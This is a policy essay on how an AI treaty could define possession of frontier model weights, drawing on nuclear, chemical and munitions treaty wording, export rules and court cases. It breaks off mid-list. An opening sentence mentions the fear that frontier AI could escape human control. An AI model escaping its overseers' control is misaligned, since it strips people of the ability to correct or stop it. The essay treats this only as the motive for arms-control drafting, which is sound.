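# What counts as possessing a frontier AI model under an international agreement

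## What a frontier model consists of, and who handles it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, able to write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some researchers fear that such systems could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. Since 2023 they have drafted international agreements to limit them, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Most of these drafts limit the making of new models. An agreement could also limit who may have one, and its drafters would then need to define "having" a model. This is harder to define for a model than for a warhead, because a model is a set of files that can be in ten countries at once, and most people who use it never receive the files.

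### From the training cluster to the user

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights and runs an enormous quantity of text through the program as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the program predicts the next token, measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned, in a form nobody can simply read. Competent engineers can often rewrite the program, which may run to a few thousand lines, but recreating the weights means paying for the training again.

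No single chip can train a frontier model, so the developer spreads the work over a cluster of thousands of AI chips in a data centre. The cluster periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of all the weights, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Complete copies of a nearly finished model therefore exist well before anyone announces it. After the main training run, the developer does a usually smaller round called *post-training*, which teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. *Fine-tuning* means any further training of an existing model, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it.

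The developer stores the finished weights as ordinary files, normally with backups in more than one building. Storing them requires only disks, not AI chips.

To use the model, someone copies the files to a serving machine and loads them into its chips' memory. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called *inference*. The machine takes in the user's text, uses the weights to compute one new token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. One loaded copy can serve many users at once, and a popular service keeps many copies loaded, often in several countries, to handle demand and shorten the wait.

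The developer may own those machines but often rents them from a cloud firm. The cloud firm is then a *host* because its machines store or run the model, whether or not it has any say in how people use it. The *operator*, often still the developer, decides when the model runs, for whom and with what safeguards. Customers with *API access* (application programming interface) send requests over the internet and get answers back without receiving the weights.

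### Why limit possession as well as training

Model R, a hypothetical model, has one trillion weights. Its developer stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model takes up 2,000 gigabytes (GB). A single external drive can hold that, and copying it over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes under half an hour.

Training R cost a great deal more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and inference about two. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. If the laboratory trained R on 20 trillion tokens, the bill comes to

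6 × 10¹² weights × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The laboratory could produce some 60 billion such answers for the computation it spent on training. (Many large models use only part of their weights for each token. That lowers both figures together and leaves the ratio alone.)

The hardware costs differ almost as sharply. Training R would take about six months on 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips used as the standard yardstick, working at 40 percent of full speed. Four servers with eight H100s each are enough to run it, since each chip has 80 GB of memory and the 32 together hold 2,560 GB. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns against the premature creation of superhuman AI, puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at very roughly $500,000 in the *Summary* of its draft agreement. At that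 price, the chips for training R would cost more than $600 million and the chips for running one copy about $1 million.

A limit on training binds only the few who can afford to train a frontier model. It does not stop a government from buying the weights, stealing them or receiving them from an ally. It also does not cover models that already exist when the agreement is signed, even if one of them could do serious harm simply by being run. Copies are hard to take back, and a laboratory that deletes its own files may have no way of knowing whether anyone else kept a set of the weights.

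There is a reasonable case for not restricting possession. A model's files fit on one drive and are very easy to hide. MIRI considers software much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and proposes controlling the hardware instead, because only a handful of firms supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Developers have also published the weights of many models publicly, and no treaty will get those copies back. A ban on possession would also take away the ordinary benefits of existing AI, which may be what a hesitant government most wants to keep.

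These are good reasons not to rely on a possession rule alone. They are weaker objections to a possession rule added to chip controls, because a hidden copy of R is of little use without the chips to run it.

### What the current drafts regulate

The draft agreements focus mostly on hardware. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) lists four proposals for limiting frontier development and takes a cap on training computation as the working model. Finke notes that even this cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation.

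MIRI's draft is the most detailed of its kind. The institute published it in November 2025. An earlier version appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. The training limits, which are the same in both versions, are in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
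| Any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and an international body may monitor it |
| Runs below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

The international body can grant exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The newer version is stricter about the middle band. According to MIRI, both American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve runs in that band. By these numbers, training R was 120 times over the limit.

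R may already exist when the agreement takes effect. The definitions in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* cover this case by counting any further training of an AI that predates the treaty as post-training. This limits the additional training to 10²³ FLOP, instead of the 10²⁴ FLOP that would otherwise be allowed. For R, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens in one run, which leaves room for a good deal of fine-tuning.

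The other important threshold is for chips and is measured in *H100-equivalents*, each a computing capacity of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster" if the chips are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on jobs together. States must put every such cluster in a declared facility and let inspectors monitor it. Two eight-chip H100 servers total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so a third in the same building would make them a covered cluster. MIRI compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

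The figure makes sense as a limit on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training R from scratch would take them around 240 years. The figure works much less well as a limit on *running* R, because the definition counts speed but ignores memory, which determines whether a model fits. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, too little for R. Nvidia's H200 computes at the same speed but has 141 GB of memory, so sixteen H200s have 2,256 GB. A cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could therefore load R in full.

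If Anyone Builds It lists sixteen definitions in Article II. None is for possession, and none is for deployment either, although Article I forbids states to "develop" or "deploy" artificial superintelligence. The rest of the treaty does not fill the gap. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the full text, four later provisions come near the subject:

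- Article VII lets inspectors restrict how chips operate in order to tell "permitted inference from prohibited training". Running an existing model is, by implication, allowed.
- Article IV entitles the international agency to ask for checkpoints of a monitored model, including the final one. The agency itself would then hold copies, on terms that the drafters left to an annex.
- Article XIII bars states from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. This applies to the agency's own testing and protects trade secrets. It does not limit what the owner may keep or hand over.
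- Article XV covers withdrawal. A departing state must cooperate so that it will be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems", including systems above the treaty's thresholds.

The treaty's withdrawal article comes closest to being a rule on existing models, but the measures it specifies apply to equipment. A departing state must give up or disable its chip clusters and chip-making machinery. It is not obliged to delete weights, so it could leave with a stored copy of R and look for chips afterwards.

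The institute's May 2026 summary, the newest account of the agreement, covers all fifteen articles but adds no rule on holding or running existing models. The omission looks deliberate, because the drafters thought it was infeasible to stop people from using older models with public weights, but feasible to stop large modifications. They also judged, in August 2025, that using existing models would not bring superintelligence much closer because the models were not capable enough. Anyone who doubts that this is still true will need a separate rule on possession or use, because the training limits do not cover either.

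One draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would require each state to prohibit the civilian or military "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its first article defines nine terms, including "compute" and "whistleblower", but does not define "possession".

### Model R in six states

To see how much depends on the missing definition, suppose that R is a *covered model* (one the agreement limits, whatever threshold it sets) and that six states are involved with it.

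| State | Who is involved | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| A | The laboratory that trained R | The original weights, with checkpoints and backups |
| B | A data centre run by a cloud firm based in A | Copies of R, running for the laboratory's customers |
| C | A government ministry | A complete copy on the ministry's own machines, cut off from outside networks |
| D | A private firm | A copy of R compressed to 4 bits per weight, about 500 GB |
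| E | A private firm | A smaller model, trained on R's answers |
| F | Businesses and individuals with API access | R's answers, and no weights |

If the laboratory finished R before the agreement took effect, MIRI's draft allows all six to continue. A and B must declare their large clusters and admit inspectors. C must do the same if the ministry's machines exceed 16 H100-equivalents, but it may keep the weights and continue running them. D's firm can probably stay below the cluster threshold. E's position depends on how much computation went into the smaller model and when. The use of R's answers makes no difference. F has no obligations arising from R.

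Under Miotti's draft, the laboratory in A and C's ministry are plainly in breach, but the text does not settle the other cases. The cloud firm in B has R on its disks and in its chips, yet it may have no right to open the files, and B's government may not know they are there. It is also unclear whether "possession" by that firm would be a matter for B, where the machines are, or for A, where the firm is based. D's firm has all of R's weights in a coarser form. E's firm has none of them, only a model with some of the same abilities. The draft sets its threshold by the computation "required to develop" a system, which could mean only the firm's own modest training run or could also include R's.

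F is the furthest from possessing R in any everyday sense, though its businesses may benefit from R nearly as much as C's ministry does. Miotti mentions API access once, in an article on emergency plans, which gives withdrawing it as an example of how a state might stop a dangerous model from spreading. This suggests concern about API access but doesn't settle whether a customer "possesses" the model or merely "uses" it. The question already matters in practice, since the United States issued an order on access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

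## Choosing the legal relation: ownership, custody, control or location

State B shows how little the bare word "possession" tells anyone. The laboratory in A owns the copies of R there, but a cloud firm has the disks. The laboratory decides when the model runs and could delete it tonight. The building stands on B's soil. A treaty can attach duties to any of these four relations:

- *Ownership* is the legal right to the model, wherever its files happen to be.
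- *Custody* means physically holding the files, whoever owns them.
- *Control* is the power to decide whether a model is copied, run, moved or deleted.
- *Location* is the presence of a copy in a place that a state governs. Treaties usually call this a place "under its jurisdiction or control".

In that last phrase, "control" refers to the place, such as an overseas base, and not to the weapon or the model. "Possess" usually means custody, sometimes together with control. Arms-control drafters have seldom relied on "possess" alone in a treaty.

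### How three weapons treaties word it

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* of 1993 has the most thorough wording. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also obliges each state to destroy the weapons "it owns or possesses" and any "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". Any one of these grounds is enough, so a state must destroy shells in a warehouse under its jurisdiction even if they belong to a private dealer.

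Article III gives each state 30 days to declare its weapons on the same grounds. It adds a category for weapons on a state's territory that another state owns and possesses and that are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control, such as a foreign military base. The host state does not have to destroy these weapons, but under the annex section *A. Declarations* it must arrange with the other state for a full declaration or explain why it cannot. Article IV requires the host only to make its "fullest efforts" to have the weapons removed from its territory within a year, presumably because it may have no right to enter the base and take them.

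A rule based purely on location would be unfair to a country where a foreign army left chemical shells behind, as Japan's did in China. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore treats weapons as "abandoned" if a state left them on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other state's consent. The abandoning state must supply the money, experts and equipment to destroy them, while the territorial state cooperates. If the abandoning state is unknown or has not joined the convention, the territorial state may ask the OPCW and other parties for help.

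The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 works differently, because it lets five states keep their weapons. Article I forbids those five to transfer nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons" to anyone, "directly, or indirectly". Article II forbids all other parties to receive either, or to manufacture or otherwise acquire the weapons. Neither article contains the word "possess". The drafters concentrated on how a new state might acquire nuclear weapons, so the treaty's reach depends heavily on what "transfer" and "control" mean.

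Half a century later, the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) prohibited hosting separately from possession. Article 1(a) forbids a party to "possess or stockpile" nuclear weapons, and Article 1(g) forbids it to allow "any stationing, installation or deployment" of them on its territory or in any place under its jurisdiction or control. Article 1(g) would be largely redundant if "possess" already covered a host. A party that owns, possesses or controls such weapons must take them out of service at once and destroy them, whereas a party hosting another state's weapons must ensure their prompt removal. No state that hosts foreign nuclear weapons has joined, so nobody has applied the wording to a real case.

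### Who controls a bomb on an ally's base

The United States keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) examines whether this breaks the NPT. In peacetime the United States has custody and control of the weapons. Allied crews train to use them, allied governments take part in the planning, and NATO policy allows the United States to authorise the crews to use them in a war.

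Critics argue that moving bombs to an ally and training its crews is already a "transfer", and that shared planning and wartime use give the ally "control". NATO governments answer that a transfer happens only when another state has both the weapon and control over it. The United States told the Soviet Union in April 1967 that no transfer would occur "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point, in its view, the treaty would no longer apply.

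Dictionary definitions support both sides. "Transfer" can mean moving something from one place to another, or handing over possession or control of it. "Control" can mean a restraining influence, which an ally has by taking part in planning, or power over the thing itself, which an ally does not have on its own.

The vagueness was deliberate. In the negotiations, Britain's delegate defined proliferation as a state gaining the power to fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear power's consent. Under that definition, an ally could do almost anything with the weapons except fire them on its own. The Soviet Union opposed giving allies any share in control but could accept bombs on allied soil if a nuclear power kept command of them. Many non-aligned states opposed both. Latin American governments proposed text that covered receipt, storage, installation and "any form of possession", including possession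 by others on a state's behalf. By April 1966 the full committee had little hope of agreeing, so the two superpowers worked out the articles between themselves. The United States gave up its plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force and, on Hood's account, looked for wording loose enough to satisfy the Soviet Union without changing the existing arrangements.

Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Honolulu, defends the arrangements against Chinese criticism. It argues that NATO's practice was public knowledge throughout the negotiations and that the drafters worded the treaty specifically to allow it. Hood finds no evidence that all the negotiators knew the American reading. The United States published that reading only eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed, and a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing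 of it. The two accounts are partly compatible. The stationing was public knowledge, and India complained at the time that the text did nothing about it, but Hood finds no discussion in the full committee of the theory that the treaty lapses in wartime.

State practice never settled the argument. The first review conference, in 1975, declared that all parties had faithfully observed both articles, although both superpowers openly kept nuclear weapons on their allies' territory. Objections continued for decades. Russia called NATO's arrangements a "blatant violation" in 2015, but in 2023 it began moving its own warheads to Belarus and cited NATO as the precedent. Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, argues that certain sharing agreements are legal. Hood thinks the treaty's text cannot settle whether stationing, training or planning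 is legal.

Hood does conclude firmly that handing an ally the bombs in a war would breach the NPT. A state that wants to leave the treaty because of extraordinary events must give three months' notice, which would make little sense if the treaty automatically stopped applying in war. In 1985 the parties also agreed that they must prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". The American bombs are still in Europe, and Hood would rather challenge the whole practice through Article VI, the duty to pursue disarmament, than keep arguing about "control".

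### Hosting another state's mines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty gives each party four years to destroy the antipersonnel mines under its "jurisdiction or control". The United States, which has not joined, stored mines in several countries that had. Human Rights Watch's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002) reported 123,000 in Norway, 115,000 in Japan, 112,000 in Germany, 11,000 in Qatar and 10,000 at Diego Garcia, a British territory in the Indian Ocean.

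Germany, Japan and Britain said the treaty did not require them to act on these mines. Britain said that "US stocks do not fall under our national jurisdiction or control". The mines at Diego Garcia were aboard American supply ships, and Human Rights Watch pointed out that Britain had not explained what would happen if someone brought them ashore and loaded them onto aircraft. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines held that hosting the mines always breached the spirit of the treaty, and also breached its letter if the host had jurisdiction or control over them. Norway avoided the argument by agreeing with the United States that the mines would be removed by 1 March 2003, Norway's own deadline for destruction.

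Records of stockpile destruction largely followed the narrow reading. Human Rights Watch's *Antipersonnel Mine Stockpile Destruction* (2003) listed Germany, Japan and Britain among 38 states that had finished destroying their stocks, although it also noted American mines in all three. The organisation's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019) reported that no party had missed the first deadline, in March 2003.

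Campaigners made a different argument under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids parties to assist anyone in a prohibited act such as stockpiling. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024) therefore treats hosting another state's stocks, or letting them cross one's territory, as unlawful assistance. This argument does not depend on who controls the base where the stocks are held. An early count in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Interpretative Issues* found at least 33 parties and signatories that read the convention as banning transit, foreign stockpiles or both. The coalition believes a majority agrees and says a small number of states do not.

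Germany's implementing law forbids moving cluster munitions into, out of or through the country. The Monitor took Germany off that list in 2024, after a German broadcaster reported, with confirmation from a US Army spokesperson, that American cluster shells from a base in Miesau had gone to Ukraine through Germany and Poland. German officials said they could not confirm that any such weapons had been on the bases. In the *CMC Statement on Stockpile Destruction and Retention* (2025), the coalition still reminded parties to oppose transit.

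A clear national law did not stop the shells from being moved in a country whose officials could not say whether the shells were there. A government that hosts data centres will often know even less about the files stored in them.

### How a duty on a state reaches a firm

Treaties bind governments, but private firms build and run most frontier models. The same problem arises with cluster munitions. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's monitoring report, the US State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a plan to send almost 50,000 cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American private firms. Of the four countries involved, only Bulgaria is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its obligations regarding its firms depend on how the convention's duties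 apply to them.

*Territory* is the simplest link. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory, whatever their home country, from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and to make violations a crime. Under a similar rule, Bulgaria would have to act if the munitions crossed its territory.

If they never do, Bulgaria would need a rule based on *nationality*. Article VII extends each party's criminal law to its nationals' acts anywhere in the world, but only if those nationals are "natural persons", meaning human beings. A Bulgarian broker who arranged the shipment from Istanbul would be liable under such a rule, but the broker's company would not. That would be a serious gap for AI, since the cloud firm in B is a company from A. The United Nations treaty of 2017 more broadly requires each state to suppress prohibited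 activity "by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". That wording does not limit "persons" to human beings, so A could fairly read it as covering a company incorporated in A.

Both treaties also impose a *duty to legislate*, and Security Council Resolution 1540 consists mostly of that duty. The Council adopted it in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every member state, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. Each state must enact and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution does not define "possess", so each legislature has to decide what it means. That is tolerable for warheads but more awkward for files, because national laws differ on what counts as possessing one.

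Another drawback of copying the resolution for AI is that the laboratory would arguably no longer count as a non-state actor if A licensed it to hold R. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state.

The effect of a duty to legislate also depends on the laws that states adopt. Handicap International reports that 33 of the cluster munitions convention's 112 parties have passed specific legislation and that another 42 consider their existing laws sufficient. The other 37 are in neither group.

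### Applying the four relations to A, B and C

The first option is to copy the chemical-weapons wording and replace "chemical weapons" with "covered models". The ministry in C is part of the state, so C plainly possesses R. The governments of A and B neither own nor hold any weights, so the duty applies to them only because copies are in places they govern. When the industry is private, the duty applies almost entirely through the location clause, and a treaty limited to models a state "owns or possesses" would miss the country where the laboratory trained R.

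The drafter could instead have national laws carry the duty to firms as well, and choose a single relation:

| The duty follows | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The laboratory, for all its copies at home and abroad | Nobody | The ministry, if it bought the copy outright |
| Custody | The laboratory, for the files it keeps itself | The cloud firm | The ministry |
| Control | The laboratory, for its own copies and those in B | The cloud firm, in part | The ministry |
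| Location | The government | The government | The government |

An advantage of using ownership is that a laboratory that moved its service to a country outside the agreement would still be answerable in A. But ownership fails badly for C. If the ministry stole its copy, or holds it under a licence, the laboratory is still the owner. The duty to delete would then fall on a company with no access to the machines, and the ministry would have no such duty.

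A custody test handles C easily, but it also counts the cloud firm in B as a possessor, even though that firm may be unable to read the encrypted files on its own disks. The bigger weakness is that the laboratory could easily avoid any duty of its own by moving all its files to storage rented from other firms, then carry on as before.

Defining possession as control closes that loophole, because the laboratory still decides what happens to the rented copies. The cloud firm is a harder case because it may have only some of the powers that make up control. It can switch off the machines and erase the disks, but its contract may forbid it to run R for itself or copy the files elsewhere. The drafter must therefore say whether one power is enough. If it is, every data centre that can switch off its machines controls the models on them. If a holder needs all the powers, a laboratory could avoid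 meeting the definition by giving its cloud firm a veto over deletion.

The NATO argument could arise here too. Suppose A promises to let B's government take over the copies of R in an emergency. Under the British test of the 1960s, B has no control until A agrees. But the bombs in Germany are in American custody, whereas the on-site staff at the servers in B work for a company that must obey B's courts, so B could take a readable copy without A's permission. A drafter who wants to prevent this should forbid arrangements to hand over control later and state that the rule applies in wartime.

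Location is the simplest of the four, but B would probably like it least, since it makes B responsible for a foreign company's files. B could borrow Britain's argument and say the files are A's responsibility. This argument would be weak for a commercial data centre, which is subject to B's law like any other business. It would be stronger if the servers were on a military base that A runs in B. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for host states would fit that case, because it would require B to arrange a declaration and press for removal even without authority over the base.

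### What copying changes

All this wording assumes an object that is in one place at a time. When the United States ships a mine out of Norway, Norway has one fewer mine, but when the laboratory sends R to C, the laboratory and the cloud firm in B still have their copies.

This makes "transfer" an even worse word for weights than for bombs. In its narrower sense, transferring a thing means giving it up to someone else, but a laboratory that sends out a copy keeps its own. A ban needs to cover providing a copy or making one available. "Control" also needs to account for copies. American control of a bomb in Germany is a reason to say that Germany does not control it, because there is only one bomb. But the laboratory's control over its own copies of R doesn't affect what C's ministry can do with another, so the duty has to refer to control over *any* copy.

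Norway's solution would not work here either, because sending the files back to A accomplishes nothing unless the cloud firm also deletes its copies. Counting copies would also not help much. If the cloud firm deletes 49 of its 50 copies of R, it can restore all 49 within hours, and a busy service may load and unload copies all day. Counting is more useful for weapons because each one destroyed is one fewer in the world. Under the chemical convention, states declare the aggregate quantity of weapons at each site, and Handicap International reports that 42 parties to the cluster convention have destroyed all 1.49 million munitions they declared. For R, a declaration would be more useful if it named who holds the model and where, and a duty to give it up would have to mean keeping no copy.

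Forgotten copies are also likely. The laboratory might end its contract in B and leave a backup on a disk that nobody checks. The rule on abandoned chemical weapons suggests who should pay to remove such a copy. The same convention also requires a state that discovers weapons after its first declaration to report, secure and destroy them, and that provision may be more useful here.

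## Holding the weights: complete, encrypted, split and published copies

Under the narrowest definition, only those who hold a copy of a model's weights possess it. In the worked example, the laboratory in A and the ministry in C possess R because they have complete sets of its weights, while the businesses in F do not because they have only its answers. Drafters who want to cover people who view a file without keeping it usually make access a separate offence. The harder cases depend on what is on the disk and on whether the law treats a file as something a person can possess.

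### Can anyone possess a file?

English civil courts have doubted that anyone can possess data. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's database refused to hand over the database until the publisher paid its bills, much as a garage may keep a car until the owner pays for the repair. The Court of Appeal held that the company had no such right, because the right depends on possession and nobody can possess something intangible.

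Trade lawyers face a more practical version of the problem with bills of lading, shipping documents that let whoever holds the paper claim the cargo. An electronic bill is worthless if two people can each present a perfect copy. Where national law requires possession of a document, Article 11 of the Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2017), accepts a reliable method that gives one identified person "exclusive control" of the electronic record. Transferring control then counts as transferring possession. The commission preferred "control" because legal systems define "possession" differently, according to *Defining control of an electronic bill of lading*, an article in a shipping-law journal. Britain's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 keeps the word "possession", but only for documents in a system that prevents more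 than one person from controlling them at once.

Model weights fail this exclusivity test because anyone who can read the files can copy them. If the test applied to R as a whole, nobody would possess R, because the laboratory and C's ministry each have a working set. A state could escape the rule by leaving a spare copy with an ally. The drafter could apply the test to each copy separately, but then "exclusive" would only create a loophole for copies that two people share. Exclusivity makes sense for a document that entitles one person to a cargo, but a limit on dangerous models has to bind every holder.

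Criminal law is a better guide, because it has long treated files as things people possess. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) has two such offences. Article 9 covers possessing child abuse images "in a computer system or on a computer-data storage medium". Article 6 covers possessing a hacking tool, including a computer program, but only if the holder intends to use it for one of the convention's computer crimes. Article 6 also exempts authorised testing and lets a state require that someone hold a certain number of tools before the offence applies. Parties may opt out of both possession offences.

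A court has now applied similar reasoning to an AI model. The photo agency Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that the remaining claim concerned importing, possessing or dealing with an "article" that the company knew, or had reason to believe, was an infringing copy. In November 2025 the High Court held that an "article" can be intangible, according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI* notes that storage can be intangible too, for example in the cloud.

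Getty still lost, because the judge found that the model does not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and so is not a copy of them. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point with "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The appeal was due to be heard in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The ruling on "article" is useful for a treaty because it makes it difficult to argue, at least in Britain, that a model falls outside a possession rule merely because it has no physical form. The ruling does not bind other countries, so a treaty should state that possession includes data in electronic form.

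### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Britain has made it a crime to possess certain AI models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". A service can be supplied, but it is unclear what possessing one would mean.

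The offence is not yet a working precedent. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions came into force automatically two months later, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. Section 72 was not one of them. In late August, the government's legislation site still listed Section 72 and the matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, in Part 5 of the Act, as awaiting a start date.

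Still, it offers two defences to a possession charge that would matter for model weights. One is that the defendant did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. The other is that someone sent it to the defendant without being asked and the defendant "did not keep it for an unreasonable time". The defendant has the burden of proving either defence.

Internet companies get broader protection. A network that only carries a user's data does not commit the offence, even if its equipment briefly stores the data on the way. A service that keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery is also protected if it promptly removes them on learning that the source is gone. A host that stores a user's files is protected if it did not know what they were and, once it knew, "promptly removed the information or disabled access to it".

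If a treaty copied these exemptions for covered models, they would protect a cloud firm whose customer had hidden R among its backups, but not the cloud firm in B, which signed a contract to run R and has known about it from the start. To permit that kind of hosting, the agreement would need a licence or a separate exemption. The copied exemptions would also have to omit "disabled access", because a host that only blocks downloads still has the weights.

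Two other features of the British offence would work badly in a treaty. The offence covers tools made or adapted for a criminal purpose, but the concern about frontier models is that a general-purpose system might help with a weapon even though nobody built it for that. A treaty would therefore have to identify R by a computation threshold or a list of named models. The Act also gives Britain's intelligence services a defence for their own work. An equivalent exemption in a treaty would excuse C's ministry, which is the kind of holder the agreement most needs to cover. A narrower exception is easier to defend. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved testers possess the generators, and an agreement could similarly let named safety institutes hold R.

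The Act is stricter on companies than the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rule on acts abroad applies only to human beings. Companies incorporated in the United Kingdom can commit the British offence overseas, and directors who consent to it are also liable. For generators of fake intimate images, however, Parliament chose to criminalise making and supplying them, but not possessing them, in the same Act's section on *Purported intimate image generators*.

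### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The United States wrote what is probably the most detailed government text on model weights, then withdrew it before anyone had to comply. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a category, 4E091, for the "parameters" of advanced models, meaning any value a model learns in training. The category applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and fine-tuning counted towards the total. At 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, R would have been just above the threshold.

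The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to restrict the weights because they are the part of a model that outsiders cannot recreate without thousands of advanced chips. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. The bureau considered even one leak extremely dangerous, because a terrorist group that obtained a copy might permanently have the model's full abilities. The bureau added no restrictions on API access, so that customers abroad could keep using models whose weights they could not have.

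The rule required a licence to export weights to any country. It set a presumption of approval for 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and a presumption of denial for everyone else. But the bureau accepted that American developers might need to store models near their foreign customers. If it followed specified security measures, a company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States or a partner country could therefore receive weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

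If A is the United States and B is neither a partner nor under embargo, the laboratory could store R in the data centre in B without a licence, because the cloud firm is from A. If a local company owned the same building, the laboratory would need a licence and would probably not get one, even though the files and location would be the same. The bureau distinguished these cases by which government could discipline the company, which a test based only on who holds the weights leaves out. C's ministry could not use the exception unless C was a partner, whatever security the ministry promised.

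Sending the weights abroad to be altered would not have removed the controls either. The rule extended to weights made outside the United States if the training used chips subject to American controls. A note specified that this included weights trained further by *fine-tuning* or *quantization* (storing each weight with fewer bits). Someone who trained a model on controlled chips and then fine-tuned it on uncontrolled ones would still have had a controlled model. Without such a clause in a treaty, people could avoid its controls by doing the last step on uncontrolled chips.

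The rule exempted published weights, along with further training of them up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a benchmark based on the best published model, whichever was higher. If R were the best published model, its users could add about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens and 300 times what MIRI's draft would allow in one run. The rule also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best published one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them.

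The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it. It objected that the rule would burden companies and offend the many countries outside the list of partners. The text shows how a government might describe weights in law, but the category was never applied in practice. The rule also covered sending weights, not holding them, so a foreign ministry that had obtained R before the rule took effect would not have broken it by keeping the files.

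### Encrypted copies

To encrypt R, the laboratory scrambles the files with a secret number called a key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. An ordinary computer can use the key to restore the weights. The 2,000 GB on the disk are as useless as random data to anyone who lacks the key, and nobody could find the key by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

A rule that treats encrypted weights the same as usable ones covers every backup company that stores them, although none could run the model. Ignoring encrypted copies creates a worse problem, because a country could import them openly for years and then receive the key, which is 64 characters in hexadecimal, by telephone on the day it leaves the agreement.

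American export regulations have handled this since 2016 by separating the files from the key. Sending, taking or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if it meets three conditions:

- The data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
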